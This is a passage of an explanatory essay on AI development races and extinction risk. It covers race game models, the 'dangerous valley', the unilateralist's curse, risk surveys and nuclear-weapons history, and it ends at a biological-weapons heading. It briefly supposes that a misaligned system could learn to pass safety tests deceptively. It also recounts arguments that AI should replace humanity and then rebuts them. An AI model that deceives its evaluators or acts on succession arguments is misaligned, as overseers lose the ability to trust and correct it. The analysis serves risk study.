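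At Anthropic, Amodei expects more time for research to help a great deal, but Hubinger admits there is no plan yet, which suggests that a builder without rivals might fail too. Withdrawing also achieves less if there are many builders, because the others would still be racing each other.

Tan contrasts the suicide region with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, which covers the choice before a race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan instead assumes that the race is already under way and that each side expects the other to continue.

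They also interpret recent history differently. Roussel and his co-authors see the expert warnings, summits and new safety institutes of 2023 and 2024 as signs that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would bring a moratorium closer. Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of the danger. Both observations are accurate, and together they suggest that fear was growing but had not yet changed what either country thought the other would do.

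### Slowing down together

Real companies can slow down, watch what a rival does, and speed up again if necessary, but models of a single decision leave this out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the companies' top speed. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits, and it becomes more likely as the gap grows.

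A company's profits grow at rate α as it advances at full speed and shrink at rate β as its rival does. If both companies slow to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Fudenberg and Koh compare these losses with the rate of disaster that racing would bring, averaged in a suitable way. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they find that:

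- If the rate is below 0.5, the companies race, because the profits are worth the risk.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above 1, they can sustain pacing, and racing regardless is no longer stable.

So greater danger does produce restraint here, contrary to Tan's result, because the risk at any moment depends on the most capable system in existence. If the leading company slows down, it immediately lowers the risk, including the risk to itself. A company that is behind can't, because slowing down doesn't change the capabilities of the leader's system.

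In the middle range, two companies can keep to a safe pace if each threatens to race permanently once the other starts racing. Both do better when both keep to that pace, but neither can achieve this alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival races gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is small, but enough for a company that only wants profit to keep racing.

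Companies can carry out this threat only if they can see each other's progress. A company that develops a model in secret can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, a long enough period of secrecy makes pacing impossible. The leading companies do test their newest models privately.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour openness about capabilities, whereas Armstrong and his co-authors found that it increases the danger. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so a team that learns a rival is close can use that information only to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, teams keep making decisions, so they can also use the information to catch a rival breaking an agreement. Tan expects openness to help early in a race but to be dangerous near the end, when a country that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

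In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies lose only their profits in a disaster. Owners who also care about staying alive should be willing to slow down at lower levels of risk. But the model includes only two companies, and both can see the safety threshold. Real companies disagree about how far safety research has come, so one might sincerely believe it was keeping to a safe pace while its rival thought it was cheating.

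### The dangerous valley

Making a system safer can put people in more danger. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the dangerous valley problem. If a system is very badly aligned, its developer won't deploy it, because the developer would suffer too and the system would probably be useless. If a system is very well aligned, the developer deploys it and accidents are unlikely. A system in between is safe enough for its developer to gain by deploying it, but still too dangerous for everyone else.

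The valley exists because the owner gets more of the benefits than other people do, while everyone shares the risk. Suppose that A from the two-player example has no rival. A values a safe system at 1 and the world without it at 0.9, so A will deploy once the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. Suppose the rest of humanity also values the world without the system at 0.9, but values a safe system belonging to A at only 0.92. They would want A to wait until the risk was about 2%. At a 15% risk, A would not deploy the system. If alignment researchers reduce the risk to 8% and then stop, A deploys it and exposes everyone to that risk of extinction.

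A rival makes A willing to accept a much higher risk of killing everyone. Without a rival, A would stop at a 10% risk. If B is building a system with a 20% risk, A's expected payoff is 0.16 if it holds back and 0.6 × (1 − r) if it races, where r is the risk when both race. Racing is therefore better for A as long as r is below 73%.

The problem can arise before a system is finished, since a sufficiently capable system may be dangerous during training. Regulators can also fall into the valley if they share the developer's enthusiasm. Guest and colleagues assume that the developer knows the risk fairly accurately. A developer that underestimates the risk could enter the valley without realising.

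They don't conclude that people should stop working on alignment, since only more of it leads out of the far side of the valley. They recommend giving someone other than the owner a say in deployment and reducing the number of groups that can deploy such systems. The valley is especially dangerous for prepotent AI because nobody can withdraw the system after a bad decision. Partial progress on alignment may also be what persuades a cautious builder to go ahead.

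### How people behave in races

There is little evidence on how real people play such games. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which countries that had fallen behind in a race for radically transformative AI regularly fought the leader. They don't report how many games the players completed or how often this happened. Players' choices also depend on what the designers tell them about the technology, so war games are better for finding possible reactions than for estimating how likely they are.

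Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analysed the decisions of 338. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

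Unsafe choices also added to a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a winner had earned. For a player who always chose unsafe development, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, unsafe development was usually a bad idea. Two players who always chose safety in a nine-round race earned 59 points each, while a player who was always unsafe against a safe rival could expect only about 12.

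People often chose unsafe development anyway, even in the 90% group. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A player's general willingness to take risks didn't predict unsafe choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and their tables suggest that its members were somewhat less careful than the others, although this contradicts one of their captions.

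The rival's previous move did predict whether a player would choose unsafe development. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. This fits the trust dilemma, in which people race because they expect others to.

The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round where both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and disappeared in a slightly different analysis. The researchers looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

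The setback also affected only the player who suffered it. The design follows *To regulate or not* (2019), a model in which unsafe developers bear the risk themselves. Players therefore never faced the central problem of prepotent AI, which is that a rival's recklessness can kill even careful developers. Each player could avoid the setback by choosing safety, which gave them a stronger selfish reason to be careful than Tan's players had, but many still took the risk.

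## What if only one group in many is willing to build it?

In a race, groups build because they fear each other, but a group might build a prepotent system even if there were no rivalry and every group wanted only what was best for the world. If any group can act alone, the one that most overrates the benefits decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

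One of their examples is the rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one. In 1859 a wealthy grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting that they "could do little harm", but they became the country's most hated pest.

### How the risk grows with the number of groups

In the model, N groups each estimate the value of an act. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error, and a group acts if its estimate is above zero. If the act is harmful and each group has a probability p of thinking otherwise, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each group has a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and the chance that at least one of four groups acts is about 50%.

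A harmful system can get built even if no group is biased. The groups' average estimate of the value of building it may be close to the truth, but whether it gets built depends on the highest estimate, which tends to rise with the number of groups. The same problem doesn't arise with good acts, because a good act fails to happen only if every group wrongly declines.

Suppose that each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a deadly system safe. The risk that somebody builds it depends on how many groups are able to, and on whether they make the same mistakes:

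| Groups able to build | Independent errors | Errors half shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 56% | 5% |

In the third column, half of the variation in each group's error comes from a shared source, such as a testing method (a correlation of 0.5, with normally distributed errors). Shared errors reduce the risk that one group is wrong when the others are right, but they also make the others a weaker check. The chance that a majority of ten groups approves the deadly system is about three in a million if they err independently, but 5% if they all rely on one flawed test. It could be much higher if the system has learned to pass that test deceptively.

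Groups also make the decision more than once. If three groups each judge a new system every year and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one fatal mistake within five years is 54%.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought that institutions usually contain the problem. A chemist who is too hopeful about a new drug does little harm, because later trials are meant to catch the side effects. He expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and wrote that future AI combined all three.

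### Sharing information, deferring and voting

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which a group that could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. Most obviously, the groups could pool their data and reasoning before any of them decides. This can fail because people often disagree even when they know the same facts. Companies may also be unable to share what they know about a dangerous system without helping others build one.

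A group can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if nobody else acts, so it should ask what it would believe if all the others had considered acting and declined. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, works through a case where each group receives a signal that the act is either good or bad. If there are three groups, each signal is right 75% of the time, and good and bad acts are equally common, the only group to see a good signal should put the chance that the act is good at just 25%.

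If every group always held back, nobody could learn anything from their inaction, so the post's solution is for each group to act only some of the time when its signal is good. With fifteen groups and the same accuracy, that is about 15% of the time. The chance that somebody carries out a bad act then falls from 99% to about 43%, but there is an 18% chance that nobody carries out a good one. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

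The post cites research finding that companies bidding in federal auctions allow for the similar "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the prize is worth. But those companies can bid in many auctions and learn from their losses, whereas nobody could learn from deploying misaligned prepotent AI. An AI company also can't tell why its competitors haven't built a system yet, since they may think it is unsafe or may just be slower.

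In the third method Bostrom and his co-authors describe, groups keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide: "comply in action, defy in thought". The groups could follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or each imagine how such a vote would go. National laws are not enough, since the country that views the project most favourably would be the most likely to permit it.

It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among groups able to build the system excludes those that could have become able to but thought it a bad idea. MIRI, for example, set out to build smarter-than-human AI and now campaigns against it. Neither MIRI nor the billions of people whose lives depend on the result would have a vote, but companies that kept going would. A wider electorate might well decide differently. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*,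 reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

Requiring every group's consent creates the opposite problem. If each of ten groups has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them blocks it. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. For prepotent AI, wrongly blocking a safe system is still much better than wrongly building an unsafe one, because people can vote again on a system they have blocked.

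### Deference can also block good acts

Bostrom and his co-authors admit that their principle looks poor when applied to history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so a vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), called it embarrassing that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church.

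*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, goes further. It adds Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others to the list of people who were right to act alone, and argues that punishment, loyalty and habit already discourage dissent more than enough. Where caution is needed, it favours arguments about specific harms over a general rule of deference.

Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They also think the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much respect for authority. In the 2013 version, they suggest that humanity may have been lucky, because its separate gambles on science amounted to one large bet that paid off.

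The historical examples have little bearing on prepotent AI. If Galileo had been wrong, other astronomers could have corrected him. A commenter on the post similarly argues that somebody else would soon have invented the machine gun, but that some inventions could now end human history. The objection is much stronger when applied to dissent inside companies. Requiring employees to go along with their colleagues would silence people like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, and make it harder for outsiders to discover a mistake. Deference is most valuable for the decision to deploy, and does harm if it extends to the discussion beforehand.

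Acting alone can also help everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that if one country learns how to handle alignment and shares its methods, others will probably adopt them.

### Are the leaders of AI projects unusually optimistic?

The curse would be worse if optimistic people were more likely to run AI projects. They may well be, since people who expect a technology to kill everyone tend not to found companies that build it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* similarly argues that people who expect fast AI progress are more likely to enter the field, so its experts probably expect human-level AI too early. This argument doesn't show that they are also too optimistic about safety.

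Opinions about the danger vary enough for selection to matter. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, estimates of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median as 5% and the mean as 16.2%.

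But several leading builders are more worried than the typical researcher. Amodei's 25% chance of things going very badly and Musk's 20% chance of annihilation are both well above 5%. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

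Outside experts seem less worried than Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population by 2100. Their median estimate was 10% if AI progress was rapid and 2% if it was slow.

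Researchers in industry do not appear to worry less about existential risk than academics do. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which only 3% of respondents named it as their greatest worry, with about the same share in industry and academia. Respondents who named a different worry may still take existential risk very seriously.

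Other evidence does point to selection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Worried staff also leave, as Coxon did. The Spokesman-Review reported that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI because he had "lost hope that they would act responsibly". Each such departure leaves a staff that is, on average, a little more willing to continue. But worried people also join. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work and fears that humanity could permanently lose control of superintelligence, joined the company's board in September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

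The leaders who speak least about the danger are harder to judge. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* recorded that DeepSeek and its leaders did not discuss extreme risks. But it also cited a Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval, so their silence may be weak evidence of what they believe.

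These figures all concern the danger from AI in general, whereas a builder's decision depends on how it thinks its own system compares with others'. Coxon says that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but race because they think no rival would be as responsible. If people at several companies believe this, most of them must be wrong. So the companies may well select for people who are confident in their own company, even though their leaders are gloomy about AI. Under Tan's saviour premium, this confidence makes gloomy builders hurry. The most direct test would be to have leaders rate their own system against their rivals', which no survey here has done.

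The most overconfident group may still be competent enough to build prepotent AI, since a group can be very good at making AI more capable and poor at judging whether it is safe. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that even the more cautious companies are reckless and that no team could build superintelligence safely with present methods.

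### Indifference, malice and confusion

The unilateralist's curse concerns people who want the best for everyone but make a mistake. Critch and Krueger also consider developers who knowingly release misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), which they call voluntary deployment. They warn that this could happen even after most of the field has learned to align powerful systems and keep them out of the wrong hands. They give three examples.

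First, some people may be indifferent to whether the human species survives, and may build a system for another purpose even though extinction is an inevitable side effect. Showing them that the system is deadly won't change their minds, because they already accept that it is.

A malicious group, such as an army or a terrorist organisation, might instead build MPAI to threaten its enemies. Critch and Krueger call the group's hope of controlling the system "misguided". A threat is useful only if the group making it can hold back once the victim gives in. The group could hold back before deployment but not afterwards, and the system would kill the group's members too. A malicious group that wants to win therefore has a selfish reason to prefer a weapon it can switch off, provided it understands what it has built. Critch and Krueger add that an army losing a development race might deploy its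 system in desperation.

In cases of confusion, a developer who would normally care about human welfare accepts a bad moral argument for deployment. The argument might come from someone indifferent or malicious, or from an AI system. This case is the hardest to notice from inside, because the developer would feel that they had learned something. Developers have some protection if they decide in advance never to deploy because of a new moral argument unless it has also convinced people outside the project.

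### Should AI succeed humanity?

Some people think AI should replace humanity, or that it would be no tragedy if it did. David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that some people building AI see this as "the natural next step in evolution", and that people in the industry have often said so publicly, according to openparliament.ca.

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the argument in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would work for people for a time and then pursue their own goals while humanity gradually disappeared. He also described people replacing themselves with digital copies of their minds. Critch and Krueger leave open whether humanity would be extinct if only such copies remained.

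Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that succession from humans to AI is inevitable. He reasons that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and take it beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will then gain power over time. He suggests that people could think of AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

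Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good or justify bringing it about now, and the eight billion people it would replace have not agreed to it. The comparison with children is more appealing, but children don't usually kill their parents, and people could create AI minds worth caring about without giving them control of the world.

The argument also holds only if the successor is worth having. A misaligned system might have no experiences at all, or spend the future on something that neither Moravec nor Sutton would value. People who want AI to carry on what is best in human culture therefore need a solution to alignment as much as anyone else, and have the same reason to wait for one.

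Better information about the risk won't deter a builder who doesn't mind human extinction, because the disagreement is about values. Pooling risk estimates helps only groups that share a goal. Where any group can act alone, one group with a very unusual moral view is enough for prepotent AI to be built. Krueger's remark shows that some people in the industry hold such a view, but not how many of them could act on it.

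### How cost limits the number of builders

For now, most people who would be willing to build prepotent AI cannot afford to. Katzke and Futerman expect that only wealthy states with control over AI companies, data centres and chip factories could carry out the first superintelligence project. A small terrorist group could not, although it might steal a finished system and avoid the cost of training one. Cost would not stop a head of state or the founder of a large company whose unusual views made them willing to build such a system.

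The barrier also gets lower as chips and algorithms improve. Suppose the first prepotent system costs $100 billion to build, and the cost of building another like it then falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost about $1.2 billion after four years and $15 million after eight. If the cost fell by 90% each year, it would reach $10 million after only four. A handful of groups could afford to build at $100 billion, but there might be thousands at $10 million. Even with a hundred groups, a disaster would be almost certain if each had an independent 5% chance of error.

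Cheap systems matter most if the leading developers hold back. Otherwise, one of them will probably deploy a prepotent system long before a small group can afford to, and the small group's intentions will no longer matter. But holding back only gains time until somebody less careful can pay for the same capability. Krueger pointed to chips as the place to intervene, because the present race requires huge numbers of them and the energy to run them. That works only as long as building a dangerous system takes a large data centre.

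## What did people do with earlier technologies they knew to be dangerous?

Physicists faced the unilateralist's curse in 1939, before anyone had begun to build an atomic bomb. The German chemist Otto Hahn had just discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, there could be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. In March, Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York to decide whether to publish work on this possibility. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two did not, and he accepted the majority's decision.

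Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and in April it showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and their war office started a nuclear project. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, praises Fermi for abiding by the vote and so avoiding the unilateralist's curse, but the vote bound only the people who took part in it.

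### The race against a German bomb

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Britain, wrote the memorandum that began the British bomb programme. They argued that no shelter would protect people from a German atomic bomb, and that the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one. They therefore urged Britain to start production at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. Frisch later said the idea was fairly obvious, so German scientists had probably had it too.

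Germany had a nuclear programme, but it didn't get far. By April 1942 a German reactor experiment was producing more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans managed this. The physicists didn't use the result to ask for a much larger programme, and the government soon gave the work a lower priority. Germany had the money, since it spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on its bomb programme, the Manhattan Project. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail.

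Ord still thinks the race was reasonable, given what the scientists knew and how bad it would have been for Hitler alone to have the bomb. He adds that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme. Ignorance made the Americans more reckless in at least one case. In 1943 they feared that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, and some of them began designing such a weapon themselves. Better information might have calmed them, but Ord expects that Germany would have expanded its programme in 1942 if it had known how serious the American one was.

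### Would the bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might ignite the surrounding air and eventually the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe worked through the physics and found the idea "just incredibly unlikely", as he told John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

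Such a fire can spread only if each heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss is radiation from hot electrons, which escapes because air is transparent to it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in Los Alamos report LA-602. They were unsure how readily nitrogen reacts, so they chose the more dangerous assumption. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but by a factor of only about 1.6 at the most dangerous one. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature.

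The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They also called for further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, a year after the first bomb test, but Bethe said the question was settled before the test.

Compton is the only leader of the project who may have named a risk he would accept. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported that he would rather accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind, and that he approved the test because the calculated odds of disaster were slightly below a limit. Inside Science gives that limit as three in a million, and Horgan gives it as one in three million. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, the first amounts to roughly 7,000 expected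 deaths and the second to fewer than 800.

Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance of ignition. The limit may therefore never have existed.

A calculated risk of a few in a million also means little unless the calculation is very unlikely to be wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the physicists made a serious error, and a 1% chance of ignition if they did. The risk is then at least one in 10,000, however small their own estimate was. Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and that the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb. He suggests a separate team should have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead.

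His evidence that such errors happen is the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium in a hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the other form, and the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force. The comparison with the ignition calculation is a little unfair, because the Bravo scientists made a best estimate, while Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately overestimated the danger. But nobody outside the project could check whether they had overestimated it enough.

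German leaders heard a similar worry. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a chain reaction would stay under control. Speer recalled that Hitler was not pleased at the thought of the Earth becoming a glowing star under his rule, but sometimes joked about scientists setting the globe on fire.

### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from using an atomic bomb unopposed. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb, so Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

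Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. When he asked them why they stayed, most said they were curious to see whether the theory was right, and that they would join the debate about using the bomb after the test. Others wanted to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

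His own departure had little chance of persuading anyone. Security officers accused him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He could easily refute much of their evidence, but they still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. He agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Forty years later, he wrote that he could not be sure he would act differently in a similar situation.

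Scientists' objections in 1945 were more about using the bomb than building it. In June, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) gave the government the views of a seven-member committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, which included Szilard. The committee wanted the government to treat the use of the bomb as a matter of long-term policy, aimed mainly at an agreement on international control (Vaynman, 2005). It warned that if no agreement followed the first demonstration, there would be "a flying start of an unlimited armaments race". Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, including Oppenheimer, were unpersuaded (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

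### The failed plan for international control

The physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was finished, and making the Soviets partners in controlling it. He interested Roosevelt, but Winston Churchill distrusted the Soviets and blocked the idea. Ord thinks Bohr's plan would have risked little, since Soviet spies already had access to the project's secrets.

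In 1946, the United States publicly offered to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. A group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous nuclear plants. Any such plant run by a nation would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, so it could work only if the Americans and the Soviets cooperated.

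Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only when the controls were working, but the Soviets wanted it to give them up first. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on LessWrong, the Soviets saw the offer as intrusive inspections in return for a mere promise. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the United Nations dissolved the commission that ran them in 1952.

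Whichever country went first would have taken a large risk. The American plan required the Soviets to open their country and stop their own project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their only advantage before anybody could check what the Soviets were building. Each government might have preferred a world without nuclear weapons and still refused the other's plan.

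Early efforts to control nuclear weapons did not fail for lack of ambition. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that even radical schemes for controlling a technology can win broad support. But by 1946 people had seen what the bomb did to two cities, and BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that future technologies may not cause such visible harm before governments have to agree on how to control them.

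### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, American officials argued about whether to answer with a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic bomb to ignite fusion. They called it the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme. The committee thought an all-out effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. It also saw no limit to the weapon's potential power, since its builders could always add more fuel.

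No member supported such an effort. Six of them wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. Both groups argued that even if the Soviets built one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its many atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that even without inspectors, other countries would very probably detect a test.

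The committee also recommended producing more material for atomic bombs and adapting them for battlefield use, so it was not against nuclear weapons in general. Its members thought restraint was safe because the United States already had a substitute for the weapon it would give up.

The commission itself voted three to two against the Super, according to Coffey's *Building the hydrogen bomb*. Strauss, one of the two commissioners in favour, argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that if the United States gave up the weapon, the Soviets could easily become the only ones to have it. He thought that they might already be close, that "a government of atheists" would not hold back on moral grounds, and that they would not believe an American promise. He also argued that the danger lay "in human behavior" and not in the weapon's physical nature, a point that does not carry over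 to prepotent AI.

Truman met his three advisers about the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009) reports that he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" When they said yes, he replied, "We have no choice, we'll go ahead." Coffey says the meeting lasted seven minutes and Truman had already made up his mind. Coffey thinks he acted for political reasons, because he needed to look tough after China had just become communist and he had learned that a Manhattan Project physicist was a Soviet spy. Truman's public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) said that work on atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

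The physicist Herbert York, first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later asked what the United States would have lost by following the committee's advice. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he compared the actual dates with those in two imaginary histories in which the United States held back and the Soviets did not.

| | First American test of a full hydrogen bomb | First Soviet test |
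|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, the Soviets would still have tested a smaller, partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953. The Americans would have detected it and started a crash programme of their own, with better computers than they had in 1950. York thinks the Soviets would probably have taken longer than they did to find a better design, because the American test of 1952 showed them that one existed and its fallout may have held clues to it. In the worst case, the Soviets would have been ahead by a few months. Building a large stockpile takes years after a first test, and meanwhile the Americans would have had enough large atomic bombs to deter an attack.

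Coffey replies that the arguments against the Super would have made no real difference even if they had convinced Truman, since the Soviets would have succeeded eventually and the Americans would have followed. York mostly agrees about the outcome. He thinks restraint had much less than an even chance of preventing the weapon altogether, but that the possible benefit was large enough to justify a small risk. York has the benefit of hindsight, since Truman could not know how far the Soviets had got. But the committee made the same argument about retaliation in 1949, and it held even if the Soviets finished first.

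Officials also worried that research would settle the question before anyone had made a decision. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes a document asking whether a programme to find out if the bomb was feasible would prejudge the more fundamental decisions that would follow. The advisory committee had pointed out that nobody could be sure a design worked without building and exploding it. A company that wants to know whether its next AI system would be prepotent has a similar problem.

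### A deterrent that nobody can call off

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn described the weapon that most resembles prepotent AI, an imagined device buried deep underground that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would set it off if its sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil. Nobody could stop it, so an enemy could not hope that American leaders would lose their nerve.

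Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He argued that a doomsday machine would meet most of these criteria but could not be controlled adequately. A failure, however unlikely, would kill too many people, and no human could intervene. Almost everyone he discussed the idea with rejected it, except some scientists and engineers who thought only about making deterrence as strong as possible.

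In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a nuclear launch system often called the Dead Hand in the West (Hoffman, *The Dead Hand*, 2009). Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the military command, a few officers in a deep bunker would receive authority to launch. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Designers had considered a fully automatic version, but Soviet leaders did not adopt it.

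Perimeter therefore made retaliation more certain but, unlike Kahn's machine, left the last decision to people. The Soviets also kept it secret, so it could not deter anyone. It was probably meant to reassure their own leaders, who would be under less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning if they knew somebody could retaliate after their deaths.

Both superpowers thus stopped short of a weapon that no one could call off. This is somewhat reassuring about people who might build prepotent AI as a threat, but less so about people who expect it to do good, because they want to deploy it, whereas a doomsday machine is useful only as long as it never goes off.

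### Biological weapons

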